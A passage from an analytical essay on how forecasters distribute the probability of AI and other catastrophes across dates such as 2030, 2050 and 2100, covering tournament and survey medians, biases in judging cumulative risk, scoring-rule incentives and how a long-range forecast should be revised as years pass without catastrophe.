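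The comparison between 2100 and 2200 avoids this problem because the wording is the same for both dates. Superforecasters placed two thirds of the risk after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI arrives. AI experts placed six sevenths of it before 2101. The experts' answers thus resemble the model in which a technology causes a catastrophe soon after it arrives or not at all. The superforecasters' answers are closer to the model of a danger that continues year after year, which, as shown earlier, puts much less of the risk before 2041. If AGI arrived around 2050, 1% by 2100 would be about 0.02% a year, and two more points over the next century would be about the same rate. (Some of those two points may represent risks unrelated to AI.)

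### Extreme forecasts at long range

The tournament's organisers have proposed confirmation bias as a less flattering explanation for the gap between near and distant figures. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Forecasters risk less embarrassment over 2100 than over 2030, because nobody will hold them to account for so distant a forecast.

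These participants may instead have expected the hazard rate to rise. Someone who thinks AI capable of killing everyone will probably arrive in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100, regardless of how honest she is or how soon anyone checks her forecasts.

The overestimation of other people's forecasts supports Karger and colleagues' explanation, since expecting the hazard to rise is no reason to misjudge what others think. This evidence is not decisive, because people who worry about AI may overestimate others' forecasts simply from spending their time with people who share their worry. The nuclear forecasts are evidence against a general version of the explanation. If distant dates made everyone's forecasts less careful and too high, the implied rate of nuclear catastrophe should rise after 2050, but it falls slightly. Karger and colleagues, however, make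 a narrower claim, about people who already held strong views on AI.

The superforecasters' medians are harder to reconcile with the idea that more distant feedback explains most of the gap. They were the more sceptical group about AI, yet their rate for AI extinction rises far more steeply than the experts'. Both groups apparently expected most of the danger to come later. The experts' implied rate also doesn't rise steadily over time, as it is no higher after 2050 than before.

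How extreme a forecast looks also depends on the measure. The AI experts' median for extinction exceeds the superforecasters' by 0.02 percentage points in 2030 and by 2.6 points in 2100, but the ratio between the two medians falls from 200 in 2030 to 37 in 2050 and 8 in 2100. A gap in points is bound to be small when both figures are close to zero, so the small gap in 2030 is not evidence that the two groups agree about the near future. The experts as a group are not the same people as the strongest believers in AI risk, who may differ from superforecasters in another way.

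A better test would compare each participant's risk curve with her forecast for the arrival of the technology she fears. If she expects it by 2028, believes it will be dangerous at once, and still gives almost no risk by 2030, fear of being proved wrong is a more plausible explanation. A low estimate for 2030 needs no such explanation if she expects the technology in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a related exercise with 22 people, divided into a concerned group and a sceptical group. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. Forecasters who name such questions in advance let others partly check their 2100 forecasts by 2030.

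On the evidence so far, a rising hazard probably explains most of the gap between the near-term and long-term medians. It may not fully explain how high the most worried participants' long-term estimates are.

### Curves drawn in full

Three dates give only a rough outline of a risk curve. A 2020 forecasting thread, also posted on the forum LessWrong, shows more of the shape because people drew their curves with an online tool. By late September 2020, it had eight predictions of existential catastrophe. Averaged together, they gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most dangerous year.

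Most participants who explained their method started from a forecast of when AGI would arrive. One multiplied that forecast by 50%, their estimate of the chance that AGI would be disastrous, and added a small constant risk from everything else. Another allowed for a short delay after AGI and treated later arrivals as less dangerous, because people would by then better understand what they were doing. A third gave 25.6% for the century, with 8% in the 2030s and 11% in the 2040s, so about three quarters of the risk fell in those two decades. This participant thought that by the second half of the century a superintelligent AI would be firmly in control and would prevent most other disasters.

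Others spread the risk more evenly across the years. One took Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century, lowered it slightly, and gave a little extra weight to the years in which forecasters expected AGI. Another built a separate curve for each cause, using Metaculus forecasts for the date of an AI catastrophe and, as a proxy for nuclear war, the date of the next war between great powers. This person had no view on the timing of biological risk and used an uninformative curve for it.

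The participant who allowed for a delay was uneasy about the resulting curve, which made a catastrophe in the 2030s seven times as likely as one in the 2090s. The participant doubted having strong enough evidence to justify that difference. But the same doubt applied to the 2190s and the 2290s, and treating every decade alike would also have produced an unreasonable curve. This is again the difficulty with the principle of indifference.

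The eight volunteers came from forums that take AI risk seriously, so their forecasts don't represent general opinion. Their curves do show how people with such views can arrive at a risk that peaks in the 2030s or 2040s. The peak comes from their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so someone who moves that date by ten years should also move much of her risk by about ten years.

### A survey from 2026

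The newest forecasts for several dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The yearly rates below are calculated from the median expert's figures.

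| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The forecast for 2100 under the rapid scenario happens to be 10%, the same as in the running example. A constant rate from mid-2026 would give a probability of about 0.6% by the end of 2030, while the median expert gave 1%. The hazard rate is high from the start, stays level until 2050 and then halves. One would expect this from forecasters who have assumed that the dangerous technology arrives by 2030, because they no longer have to allow for it arriving later. Under slow progress, the rate is low at first and peaks between 2031 and 2050. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are 5 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but the figure for 2030 is more than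 12 times as high.

Each of these figures assumes one of the scenarios, so turning them into unconditional forecasts would require a probability for each scenario. LEAP's published figure for the rapid scenario is a forecast of other people's opinions, not a probability that the scenario will occur. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the comments beneath it, the average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute reworded its report after readers objected that it had presented the figure as a probability. If progress between the two scenarios carries a risk between the two, the unconditional figures should lie between 0.08% and 1% for 2030 and between 2% and 10% for 2100.

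These ranges cannot show whether expert opinion has changed since the XPT. In 2022, its AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, without assuming any scenario. The first two figures fall within the 2026 ranges, and the third is just above. The panel also has different members.

LEAP also asked, as separate questions, whether and when a much smaller event would occur, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians as if they belonged to one person gives cumulative probabilities of about 16% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. The implied hazard rate stays between roughly 3% and 5% a year through 2050, so the experts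 evidently thought an accident or attack on this scale could happen almost as easily in the next few years as later.

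## Why near-range and long-range judgements come apart

A forecaster who gives almost no chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 10% by 2100 may expect the hazard rate to rise. She could also be making a mistake about small risks, or giving those figures because someone rewards her for them. Some of these influences widen the gap between the near and far figures and others narrow it, so saying that people are bad at probability doesn't explain the pattern.

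### Adding up small risks

The risk of a single car trip is very small, but it adds up over a lifetime of driving. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, used this to explain why so few drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, those rates give a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

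They then recruited 79 people, mostly students, and gave about half of them the probabilities for one trip and the rest the probabilities for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the single-trip group expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group. But the single-trip group also read an argument against seat belts, and the lifetime group read one for them, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the probabilities. The experiment also measured intentions rather than how likely people thought an accident was.

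Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so the average loss was the same for each, and so was the premium. Only 33% of players insured against a hazard with a 0.2% chance, although they would have lost the farm if it struck, while 73% insured against one with a 25% chance. Slovic and colleagues suggest this is because people can worry about only so many things, and start by ignoring threats with probabilities near zero.

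If forecasters do the same, they will neglect the risk at near dates. A forecaster who gives 10% for 2100 and believes the hazard rate is constant should give 0.57% for 2030, but she may treat so small a risk as nothing and write 0.01%. She takes the 10% seriously because it is larger. Her figures then imply a steeply rising hazard rate, though she has never thought about whether the danger will grow. Forecasters may not behave this way, since the farm game tested what people would pay for, not what they thought would happen.

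Other mistakes bring the figures closer together. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* cites work by Doyle and others showing that people make large, systematic errors when they judge how a repeated risk builds up. It also discusses a problem that Isaac Newton answered for Samuel Pepys, about the chances of rolling at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, and at least three with eighteen. The first probability is about 67%, although multiplying one sixth by six gives 100%.

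People underestimate cumulative risk on average, according to earlier research summarised in *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a forecaster starts from a yearly risk of 0.142%, correctly works out 0.57% for 2030, and then guesses 5% for 2100, when a constant yearly risk gives 10%. Her two estimates imply a yearly risk of about 0.065% after 2030, so she appears to expect the risk to fall by more than half when she has only added it up wrongly.

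The average may also hide two groups that err in opposite directions. *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019) found that one group of people severely underestimated cumulative flood risk and another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it made riskier choices about insurance. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of at least one flood in 30 years at a house with a 1% chance each year. The right answer is 26%. If five people say 5% and five say 37%, the average is 21%, which looks like a slight underestimate that everyone shares. Forecasters could split in the same way. Some would then appear to expect a falling hazard rate and others a rising one, even if all of them believed it was constant.

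An obvious remedy is to show people the cumulative figure. Fansher and colleagues tried this with COVID-19 on 25 November 2020, the day before Thanksgiving in the United States. They recruited 1,592 people and analysed the answers of the 532 who planned to eat with others from outside their home. One group saw a bar chart with a 40% risk for a dinner of ten people. Another saw a series of pictures that built up the 40% step by step from an infection rate of 4%. A third read a personal story about catching the virus, and a fourth saw the bar chart with part of the story. (The 40% is what one gets by multiplying 4% by ten. If the ten people's infections were independent, the chance that at least one had the virus would be about 34%.)

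After seeing the material, all four groups gave higher estimates of the risk, with no reliable difference between them. But people who saw only the bar chart became less concerned, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Fansher and colleagues suggest that people may distrust a surprising figure if they can't see where it came from, though they note that researchers dispute how robust such backfire effects are. About a month later, the groups no longer differed in their concern.

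A forecaster might react similarly to her own arithmetic. If she converts a yearly risk of 0.142% into 10% by 2100, she may find the result implausible and cut it to 3% without reconsidering the yearly figure. Seeing the steps should at least show her that she can't change one figure without changing the other.

### Asking about one year and five

Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, asked 250 first-year psychology students to estimate the probability that each of ten events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, would happen to them in the next year and in the next five years. To test whether the estimates were consistent over time, they gave students a point for each event if the one-year figure was no higher than the five-year figure. Another ten points depended on two other rules,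 for example that dying in a terrorist attack can't be more likely than dying from any cause.

The average score was 15.3 out of 20, and the lowest was 8. Jackson and colleagues don't report the date questions separately, so the average student may have lost most or all of the missing points on the other two rules. But the student who scored 8 lost 12 points, and the other two rules were worth only 10, so that student must have put at least two pairs of dates in the wrong order.

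The test is also lenient, since a student who answers 1% for both one year and five years passes it. If the risk is the same every year, a 1% risk over one year is about 4.9% over five. Researchers could make the test stricter by asking each student whether she expects the risk to change, then comparing her five-year figure with what her answer implies.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) adapted this kind of test for language models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The 50 questions concerned quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. They scored the disorder in each set of answers as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts, and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.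 Swapping two neighbouring years scores only 0.05, so a strong violation requires a much more disordered sequence. Strong violations occurred on 42% of the questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16% for GPT-4.

Nobody rewarded either model for giving an early or a late date, so forecasts can be in the wrong order even when the forecaster has no incentive to favor either. However, both models are now old, and Fluri and colleagues asked this set of questions about quantities, not probabilities. The more recent tests above found ordering mistakes in probabilities too, and far fewer contradictions when researchers asked related questions together.

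Another check is to ask a forecaster when the cumulative probability will reach a given level. If she gives 10% for 2100 and assumes a constant hazard rate, she should say it will reach 1% early in 2034 and 5% early in 2063. If she says it won't reach 1% until 2050, her probability for 2040 must be below 1%, so she can't also hold the 1.97% that a constant rate implies. Her dates and probabilities describe the same risk curve, so any inconsistency between them comes from how she was thinking when she answered.

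### Very small probabilities

People seem to judge the frequencies of rare and common events as closer together than they are. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated more common ones. Something similar could happen when one person gives probabilities for near and distant dates. Suppose a forecaster believes, on reflection, that the probability is 0.57% for 2030 and 10% for 2100, but she reports 1% and 8%. Her reported figures imply that the hazard rate falls from 0.25% a year before 2031 to 0.10% a year afterwards, though she believes it is constant.

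A forecaster may overstate a small probability if she thinks about it and treat it as zero if she doesn't. Which of these opposite mistakes she makes could depend on something as minor as whether the survey gives an example of a one-in-a-million event.

Rounding also distorts the estimates. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, the constant-rate figures of 0.57% for 2030, 1.97% for 2040 and 10% for 2100 become 1%, 2% and 10%. The implied hazard rate is then 0.25% a year to the end of 2030, 0.10% in the 2030s and 0.14% after 2040, a dip and recovery that the forecaster never intended. A minimum answer distorts the estimates more. A forecaster whose estimate for 2100 is 0.5%, but who can't enter less than 1%, has to give 1% for all three dates, which places the whole century's risk before 2031.

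The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score worsens by (q − p)². Reporting 0.1% when she believes 0.01% is a tenfold exaggeration, but it worsens her expected score by less than a millionth of a point. Reporting 11% when she believes 10% worsens it by more than a hundred times as much. Under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, the two mistakes worsen her expected score by about the same amount. An organiser who wants to know whether a forecaster's figure for 2030 is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

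### Rewards that arrive with the event

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares equally about her score in every outcome. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that this condition fails when organisers pay as soon as an event happens and forecasters prefer to be paid early.

In their example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match. Suppose a forecaster gives Alice a 50% chance of winning the match, made up of a 20% chance that she wins the second game, which ends the match, and a 30% chance that she loses the second and wins the third. The forecaster receives her score as a payment when the match ends, and values a payment after the second game one and a half times as much as one after the third.

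The early win therefore has a weight of 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3. The late win has a weight of 0.3 and a defeat has 0.5, which makes 1.1 altogether. Her best report is the winning outcomes' share of the total, 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5%. In general, if p is her true probability, q is the probability that the event happens early, and an early payment counts 1 + r times as much as a late one, her best report is

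G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If the question were whether Bob would win, her best report would fall from 50% to about 45.5%, because Bob can't win until the third game.

Hoga and Lehmann extend this to a forecaster who reports a whole risk curve. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which works like a Brier score added up over every date. If she discounts future payments at a rate r, her best report for date t is

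G(t) = F(t) × E[exp(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[exp(−rT)]

where E means the expected value and T is the date of payment, which comes when the event happens or at the final deadline. The fraction compares the average value of a payment in the futures where the event has happened by t with its average value across all futures. Early payments are worth more, so the fraction is never below 1 and she never gains by understating an early date.

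The effect could be very large over a century. The table applies their reasoning to a forecaster who believes the hazard rate is constant, gives a 10% probability to a survivable catastrophe by 2100, and discounts the future at 3% a year. The middle column assumes that she submits one curve and receives her score when the catastrophe happens, or at the end of 2100 if it hasn't. The last column assumes that she answers a separate question for each date and receives each score when the catastrophe happens, or at that question's deadline if it hasn't.

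| | What she believes | Best report, one curve | Best report, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.57% | 3.9% | 0.60% |
| By 2040 | 1.97% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| By 2100 | 10% | 29% | 29% |

A pound at the end of 2100 is worth about 11 pence to her today, so she gains little from being right that nothing happened. With a single curve, this raises her 2030 figure nearly sevenfold, a larger proportional increase than for later dates. With separate questions, she waits at most four years for her score on 2030, so that figure hardly changes, while the 2100 figure still triples. Her implied hazard rate then rises from 0.15% a year before 2031 to about 0.49% afterwards. The same impatience can therefore exaggerate the near risk or make the danger appear to grow over time, depending on how the organisers settle the questions.

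Real forecasters are unlikely to go this far. Hoga and Lehmann cite evidence that people care about being honest and appearing honest, and many may never notice that they could gain by slightly distorting their answers.

### The evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus to test whether people respond to this incentive. Metaculus awards points based on a logarithmic score soon after a question's outcome is known. They collected 2,005 yes-or-no questions in August 2024 and sorted them by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 had an open date and could end early only if the event happened, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. The main comparison left out the remaining questions, which could end early in some other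 way or were ambiguous.

Hoga and Lehmann then looked at 202 forecasters who had each made at least 80 fixed-date and 80 open-date predictions. When they gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if the date was fixed and 17.1% of the time if it was open. Their forecasts were close to accurate for fixed dates but too high for open ones.

The two kinds of question covered different mixes of subjects. About a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts concerned elections, compared with less than 3% of the open-date ones. Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the forecasts to balance the subjects and compared each person's open-date forecasts with the same person's fixed-date ones. The gap remained. In their fitted model, an event that happens 30% of the time gets an average forecast of 32.9% if its date is fixed and 36.4% if its date is open.

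This is good evidence that people overestimate the probability of open-date events, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. Nobody assigned fixed and open dates to questions at random, and Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't distinguish impatience from a mistake people make when judging open-date events. They think such a mistake is unlikely because, on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts.

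But an honest mistake would also produce that pattern. Someone who overestimates the chance of Macron dissolving the Assembly, putting it at 40%, also underestimates the chance of him not dissolving it, at 60%. Open-date questions often ask whether something will change the status quo, and forecasters may expect too much change.

The size of the gap also gives some reason to doubt that impatience explains all of it. For impatience alone to move a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, points received early would have to be worth at least 17% more to forecasters than points received late, even if every event that happened did so immediately. Half of the forecasts in the data covered 118 days or less, and a 17% difference over 118 days corresponds to a discount rate of about 60% a year. Some people may be that impatient for points on a website, and an early success may also bring them attention, but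 honest overestimation probably explains part of the gap.

Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the time a forecast covers. Their data can't be used to test this for catastrophe forecasts, because most of the forecasts covered less than a year and the longest covered about seven years.

A forecaster may face the same incentive without any formal score. People will remember her as far-sighted if she predicts a catastrophe on social media and it happens next year, but if she predicts that there will be none by 2100, she has to wait until then to be proved right. Hoga and Lehmann add that people usually blame an expert more for missing a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. Both pressures encourage forecasters to give high probabilities to catastrophes that would leave people alive to judge the forecast.

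The preferred remedy is to pay forecasters on a fixed date whatever happens. A forecaster who is paid for her 2030 forecast at the end of 2030 gains nothing by overstating the chance of a catastrophe in 2028. This works well for 2030, but few people will make much effort today for a payment in 2100.

The score must also be proper. Taggart and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating forecasters who predict when products will fail. One of them consistently expects failures too early. A simple score that rewards the probability density she placed on the actual moment of failure ranks her first, ahead of a forecaster who used the same information correctly. Two proper scores rank the better forecaster first.

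### When nobody can collect

Questions about extinction reverse the incentive. A forecaster can't collect a reward if humanity dies out, so she only has to consider the futures in which it survives. A forecast of 0% is correct in all of those futures, so she does best by reporting 0% for every date, whatever she believes.

Most forecasters won't answer zero, because they also want to be honest or useful. Suppose a forecaster gives the extinction outcomes a weight w between 0 and 1, and all other outcomes a weight of 1. Her best report is then

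G = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If w is one half, her estimate for 2100 falls from 10% to 5.3%, her estimate for 2040 from 1.97% to 0.99%, and her estimate for 2030 from 0.57% to 0.29%. All three fall by about half, so the shape of her risk curve barely changes. A reward that nobody can collect can therefore make extinction forecasts too low without making the hazard rate appear to rise.

If the organisers reward accuracy only for the nearer date, the forecaster cuts her 2030 figure to 0.29% but leaves her 2100 figure at 10%. The hazard rate implied by her figures then appears to roughly double after 2030. The XPT came close to this arrangement by promising accuracy prizes only for its nearer dates.

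There is little sign that the prizes lowered the 2030 extinction forecasts by much. Superforecasters' medians for extinction from natural hazards imply an almost constant rate, even though nobody could have collected a prize for correctly predicting extinction from those hazards either. If the prizes had sharply lowered all the 2030 extinction forecasts, that rate should have jumped after 2030, as the rate for AI extinction did. The comparison is imperfect because published estimates for asteroids and volcanoes may have left participants less room to lower their answers.

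### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method for distant dates, rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This avoids the problems of impatience and extinction, because organisers can pay the reward within months and the amount doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens. But the amount also doesn't depend on whether the group's forecasts are accurate, so if the whole group overestimates the risk for 2100, the participant who best predicts that overestimate earns the most.

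If the estimates for every date use this method, they should still follow the ordering rule. A participant who expects the others to give later dates probabilities at least as high as earlier ones has no reason to predict a lower median for 2100 than for 2050.

Forecasts can be inconsistent when a participant uses different methods for different dates. Suppose she believes that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2100, but expects the group's median for 2100 to be 1%. She should keep her own forecast for 2100 separate from her prediction of the group's median. If she submits the prediction in place of her forecast, her answers will be 2% for 2030 and 1% for 2100. She has a reason for each answer, but they are incoherent together because a catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2100.

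A smaller shift would be harder to detect. She might move her 2100 forecast only part of the way towards the group's, from 5% to 3%. Her figures would still be in the right order, but her probability of a first catastrophe between 2031 and 2100 would have fallen from 3% to 1% although she had learned nothing about the danger. That probability can rise in the same way if she expects the group to be more worried than she is.

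Participants trying to predict one another's forecasts may also look for a figure that everyone knows. There are famous estimates for the next century, such as Toby Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, but none as well known for 2030. A participant's 2100 forecast could then drift towards a published estimate while her 2030 forecast still rested on her own view of the next few years. To test for this, the organisers could compare each participant's first and last forecasts for both years with her predictions of the group's median. If participants' own forecasts moved towards those predictions for 2100 but not for 2030, the scoring method would be a likely cause.

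## How the 2100 figure should change as years pass without a catastrophe

Suppose it is the end of 2040, no catastrophe has happened, and the forecaster has learned nothing else about the danger. Her conditional interval probability for 2041–2100, which in 2027 answered a hypothetical question, now becomes her forecast for 2100:

updated F(2100) = (F(2100) − F(2040)) / (1 − F(2040))

If she spread the 10% risk at a constant rate, her figure has fallen to 8.2%. The table shows the results of the same formula at three dates for four of the earlier risk curves. In the two arrival rows, a technology causes a catastrophe as soon as it arrives or not at all.

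| How she spread the 10% in 2027 | 2100 figure at the end of 2030 | At the end of 2040 | At the end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 9.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Late arrival | 9.9% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Uncertain rate (10.5% chance of 4% a year, otherwise zero) | 8.5% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Early arrival (5% by 2040) | 9.0% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

A forecaster who gives figures for near dates commits herself to lowering her 2100 figure as those dates pass without a catastrophe, unless she learns something new. Suppose she gave 5% for 2040 and 9% for 2100. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2041 and she still says 9% for 2100, she needs new evidence to justify not lowering it. If she gave no near figures, nobody can tell whether her later forecasts are consistent with her first one.

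The figure falls for different reasons in different rows. When the rate is known and constant, the figure falls from 10% to 8.2% only because 60 years remain instead of 74. When the rate is uncertain, the lost time matters much less. If she still gave the dangerous rate a 10.5% chance in 2040, the risk over the remaining 60 years would be about 9.5%. The figure falls to 5.7% mostly because fourteen years without a catastrophe have lowered her probability of the dangerous rate from 10.5% to 6.3%.

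She would probably never give the 5.3% in the last row as her estimate, because by 2040 she should know whether the technology has arrived. If it has arrived and done no harm, the remaining risk in her model is zero. If it hasn't arrived, her figure for 2100 is 9.1%. The 5.3% is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, 42% and 58%.

### When she can still say 10%

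"By 2100" is a fixed-date horizon, which shortens every year, while "within the next 74 years" is a rolling horizon, which at the end of 2040 runs to the end of 2114. At a known constant rate, the rolling figure stays at 10%. In the uncertain-rate case, it falls to about 6.0% by the end of 2040. If the hazard rate is rising, it can go up, as the 30-year forecast for the Nankai Trough does every January. Someone who says "10% this century" in 2027 and again in 2041 may have a rolling period in mind, such as the lifetime of a child born that year.

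If she does mean the end of 2100 and has had no bad news, she can repeat 10% in 2041 only if she originally assigned no risk to the years through 2040. To keep repeating it until the end of 2090, she would have to assign all the risk to 2091–2100, at a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, which is more than seven times the constant rate.

Otherwise she needs bad news. To move from 8.2% (odds of about 0.089 to 1) to 10% (odds of 0.111 to 1), she must have seen evidence about 1.25 times as likely in a world heading for a catastrophe by 2100 as in a world that isn't. Starting from 5.3%, the evidence must be twice as likely. The constant-rate forecaster must raise her estimate of the yearly risk from 0.142% to 0.176%.

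If the technology still hasn't arrived, the early-arrival forecaster can return to 10% if news leads her to raise the risk on arrival from 11% to about 12%. If it has arrived and proved harmless so far, returning to 10% requires news that makes her give up her assumption that the danger passes at once.

This isn't very demanding, since fourteen years could easily bring news that bad, or news just as reassuring. An unchanged 10% in 2041 doesn't prove she made a mistake, but she should be able to say what she learned that offset the years without a catastrophe.

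### Searching a desk and waiting for a bus

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested whether people can make this kind of revision. They asked 61 students to imagine searching for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. The search turns up one empty drawer after another. Some students judged the chance that the letter was in the desk at all, and others judged the chance that it was in the next drawer. A matching problem was about a late bus that might have stopped running for the night.

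With n drawers and a starting probability L that the letter is in the desk, the answers after i empty drawers are

in the desk: (n − i)L / (n − iL)

in the next drawer: L / (n − iL)

After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. Falk and colleagues compare this to police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner. The police are right to grow more alert at each new door, even though they become less sure that he is in the neighbourhood.

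Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers. About two thirds of the answers came from holding something constant that should have changed. Some students kept the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points for every failure, which gives 10% after seven drawers instead of 33%. Falk and colleagues suspect the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what they knew. Some also seemed afraid of committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

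A forecaster who says "10% by 2100" in 2041 out of habit makes the same mistake as the students who kept the desk at 80%. Subtracting a fixed amount for every quiet year is less serious when the total is small. If she gave each year an equal share of her 10%, subtraction gives 8.1% at the end of 2040, and the right answer is 8.3%. For a forecaster who started at 90%, subtraction gives 73% and the right answer is 88%. That forecaster's probability of a catastrophe in the following year has meanwhile risen from 1.2% to 1.5%, so she can consistently be more worried about next year and less worried about the century. (As shown earlier, equal yearly shares imply a rising hazard rate.)

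Falk and colleagues helped some students by redrawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent the 20% chance that the letter was elsewhere. In one survey, 18 of 54 people then solved the problem. In another, 48 of 109 solved the version about the whole desk and 73 solved the one about the next drawer. But none of these 163 people then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

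A catastrophe forecast is more like the bus problem than the desk problem, so forecasters may need help picturing it. A forecaster who starts at 10%, spread equally across the years, can imagine the catastrophe in one of 740 drawers. The forecaster opens one drawer a year for 74 years, and the other 666 stay locked. If the first fourteen are empty, 60 of the remaining 726 are still to be opened, so the probability falls to 8.3%. Experienced forecasters may well do better than the students did in 1994. Falk and colleagues also used starting probabilities of 60% and 80%, where mistakes are easier to see than at 10%.

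### Changes she can see coming

If the forecaster knows that her figure will fall from 10% to 8.2% when nothing happens, why doesn't she say 8.2% today? She can't, because something might happen. In about 2% of futures the catastrophe comes by the end of 2040, and the probability that it comes by 2100 is then 100%. The average over all the futures is what she believes now:

0.0197 × 100% + 0.9803 × 8.19% = 10%

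More generally, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a version of this rule the reflection principle. She may predict that her probability will probably fall slightly, as long as a small chance of a large rise balances the likely fall.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has used the idea to argue against predictable updating. He argues that someone who expects to be far more worried once she sees very capable AI systems should be more worried already. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% for 2100 but thinks there is an even chance that by 2040 AI systems will do something that would raise her figure to 30%. That possibility alone contributes 15 points to the probability-weighted average of her possible 2040 figures, so either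 her 10% is too low or she is wrong about how likely the event is or how she would react.

The rule also limits sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that her figure will later rise above 1%. If she did, that possibility alone would put the average of her possible later figures above 0.1%.

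The principle assumes that she will change her mind only by learning things and reasoning well about them. If she expects fourteen years without a catastrophe to make her complacent, so that she will say 2% in 2041 whatever the evidence, she has no reason to say 2% today. The same is true if she expects to forget some of the evidence she has now. The principle also applies only when the question stays fixed. A rolling 74-year figure can rise predictably year after year without violating the principle, because each year's figure covers a different period.

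### Whether reaching 2030 tests a forecast for 2100

The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction from AI by the end of 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.0001%. If humanity is still here in 2031, an observer can compare how strongly each group expected that outcome. The ratio is

(1 − 0.0002) / (1 − 0.000001) ≈ 0.9998

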